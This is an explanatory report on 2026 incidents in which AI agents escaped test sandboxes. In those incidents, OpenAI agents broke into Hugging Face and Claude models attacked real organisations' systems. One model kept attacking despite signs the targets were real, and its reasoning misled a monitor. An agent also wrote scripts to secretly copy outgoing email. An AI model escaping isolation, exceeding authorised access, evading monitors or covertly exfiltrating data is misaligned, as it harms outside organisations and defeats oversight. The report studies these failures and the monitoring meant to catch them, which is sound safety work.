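In the best-known case, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for answers to test questions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, the closed-off virtual computers in which the agents worked. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service connected to the sandbox. OpenAI's checks had missed weaknesses that a highly capable model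 could find.

By then the company also had evidence that the isolation was failing. An internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet. In early July the agents used the connected service so heavily that it went down. Security staff repaired it without understanding the wider problem, and the tests resumed. Agents had internet access again by 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

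Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. According to The Stack, the Financial Times reported that someone had warned the company its training approach could lead to such a hacking incident. As with the space shuttle's eroded seals, people had seen the fault before the disaster and treated it as a problem to repair, without asking whether it undermined the case for continuing.

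Anthropic's isolation failed for a simpler reason. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions said the models had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, did have it. Anthropic and the partner had both assumed the environment was isolated, though either could have tested this. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between them and said that careful checks beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem.

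Until July Anthropic had recorded no incidents of this type, but that was poor evidence of safety because the company had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after the tests, and the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Similarly, 300 clean lifts put a bound on the failure rate only if the crew would have noticed a dropped load.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and examined 9.2 million of them more closely, without finding another case as severe. The first known incident had gone unnoticed for about half a year.

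In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence where it needed several. Nobody had measured the safety margin that layer provided.

### What developers measured afterwards

Both companies learned more about their models from these failures than from the tests they had meant to run. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is a measured estimate of what one set of safeguards contributes, but only for one kind of task.

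OpenAI also found that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if they had been running on these tests. But the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so a different incident would be a harder test.

Anthropic ran similar checks and found that the classifiers protecting one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. This is encouraging, but three cases are very few. A safeguard that misses 63 percent of such incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all three. Another monitor missed the most worrying incident because it was misled by the model's reasoning, which described the internet as a simulation. Warnings also help only if staff act on them, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes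 dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it attributed the attacks mainly to faulty operations, because the models, in their written reasoning, treated real systems as part of the exercise. It later reran parts of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model usually continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have based such strong claims on the written reasoning alone.

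In a simulated version of a similar task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation. It had no warning of misconduct this severe from its audits before release, because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. Like NASA's experiment on the shuttle's seals, the audits could measure only the failures that their designers had thought of.

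Verified isolation would not have prevented every incident. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

Further cases followed in the autumn. On 20 October, about 40 agents in a test by the company Trajectory Labs began probing the live website of the research group Epoch AI. The testers had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards switched on, though Epoch AI had not independently confirmed the model. Epoch AI's staff noticed the traffic themselves. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, 13 days after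 the first incident.

OpenAI disclosed a milder event on 18 November. An agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but was not certain.

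Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This escape test resembles the overload test that US crane crews must run before hoisting workers.

A short trial can miss a rare failure. If a model escapes in 1 run out of 1,000, a trial of 50 runs has about a 5 percent chance of including an escape, while a trial of 5,000 runs is almost certain to include one. Anthropic recommends long testing for this reason and asks partners to monitor each run as it happens.
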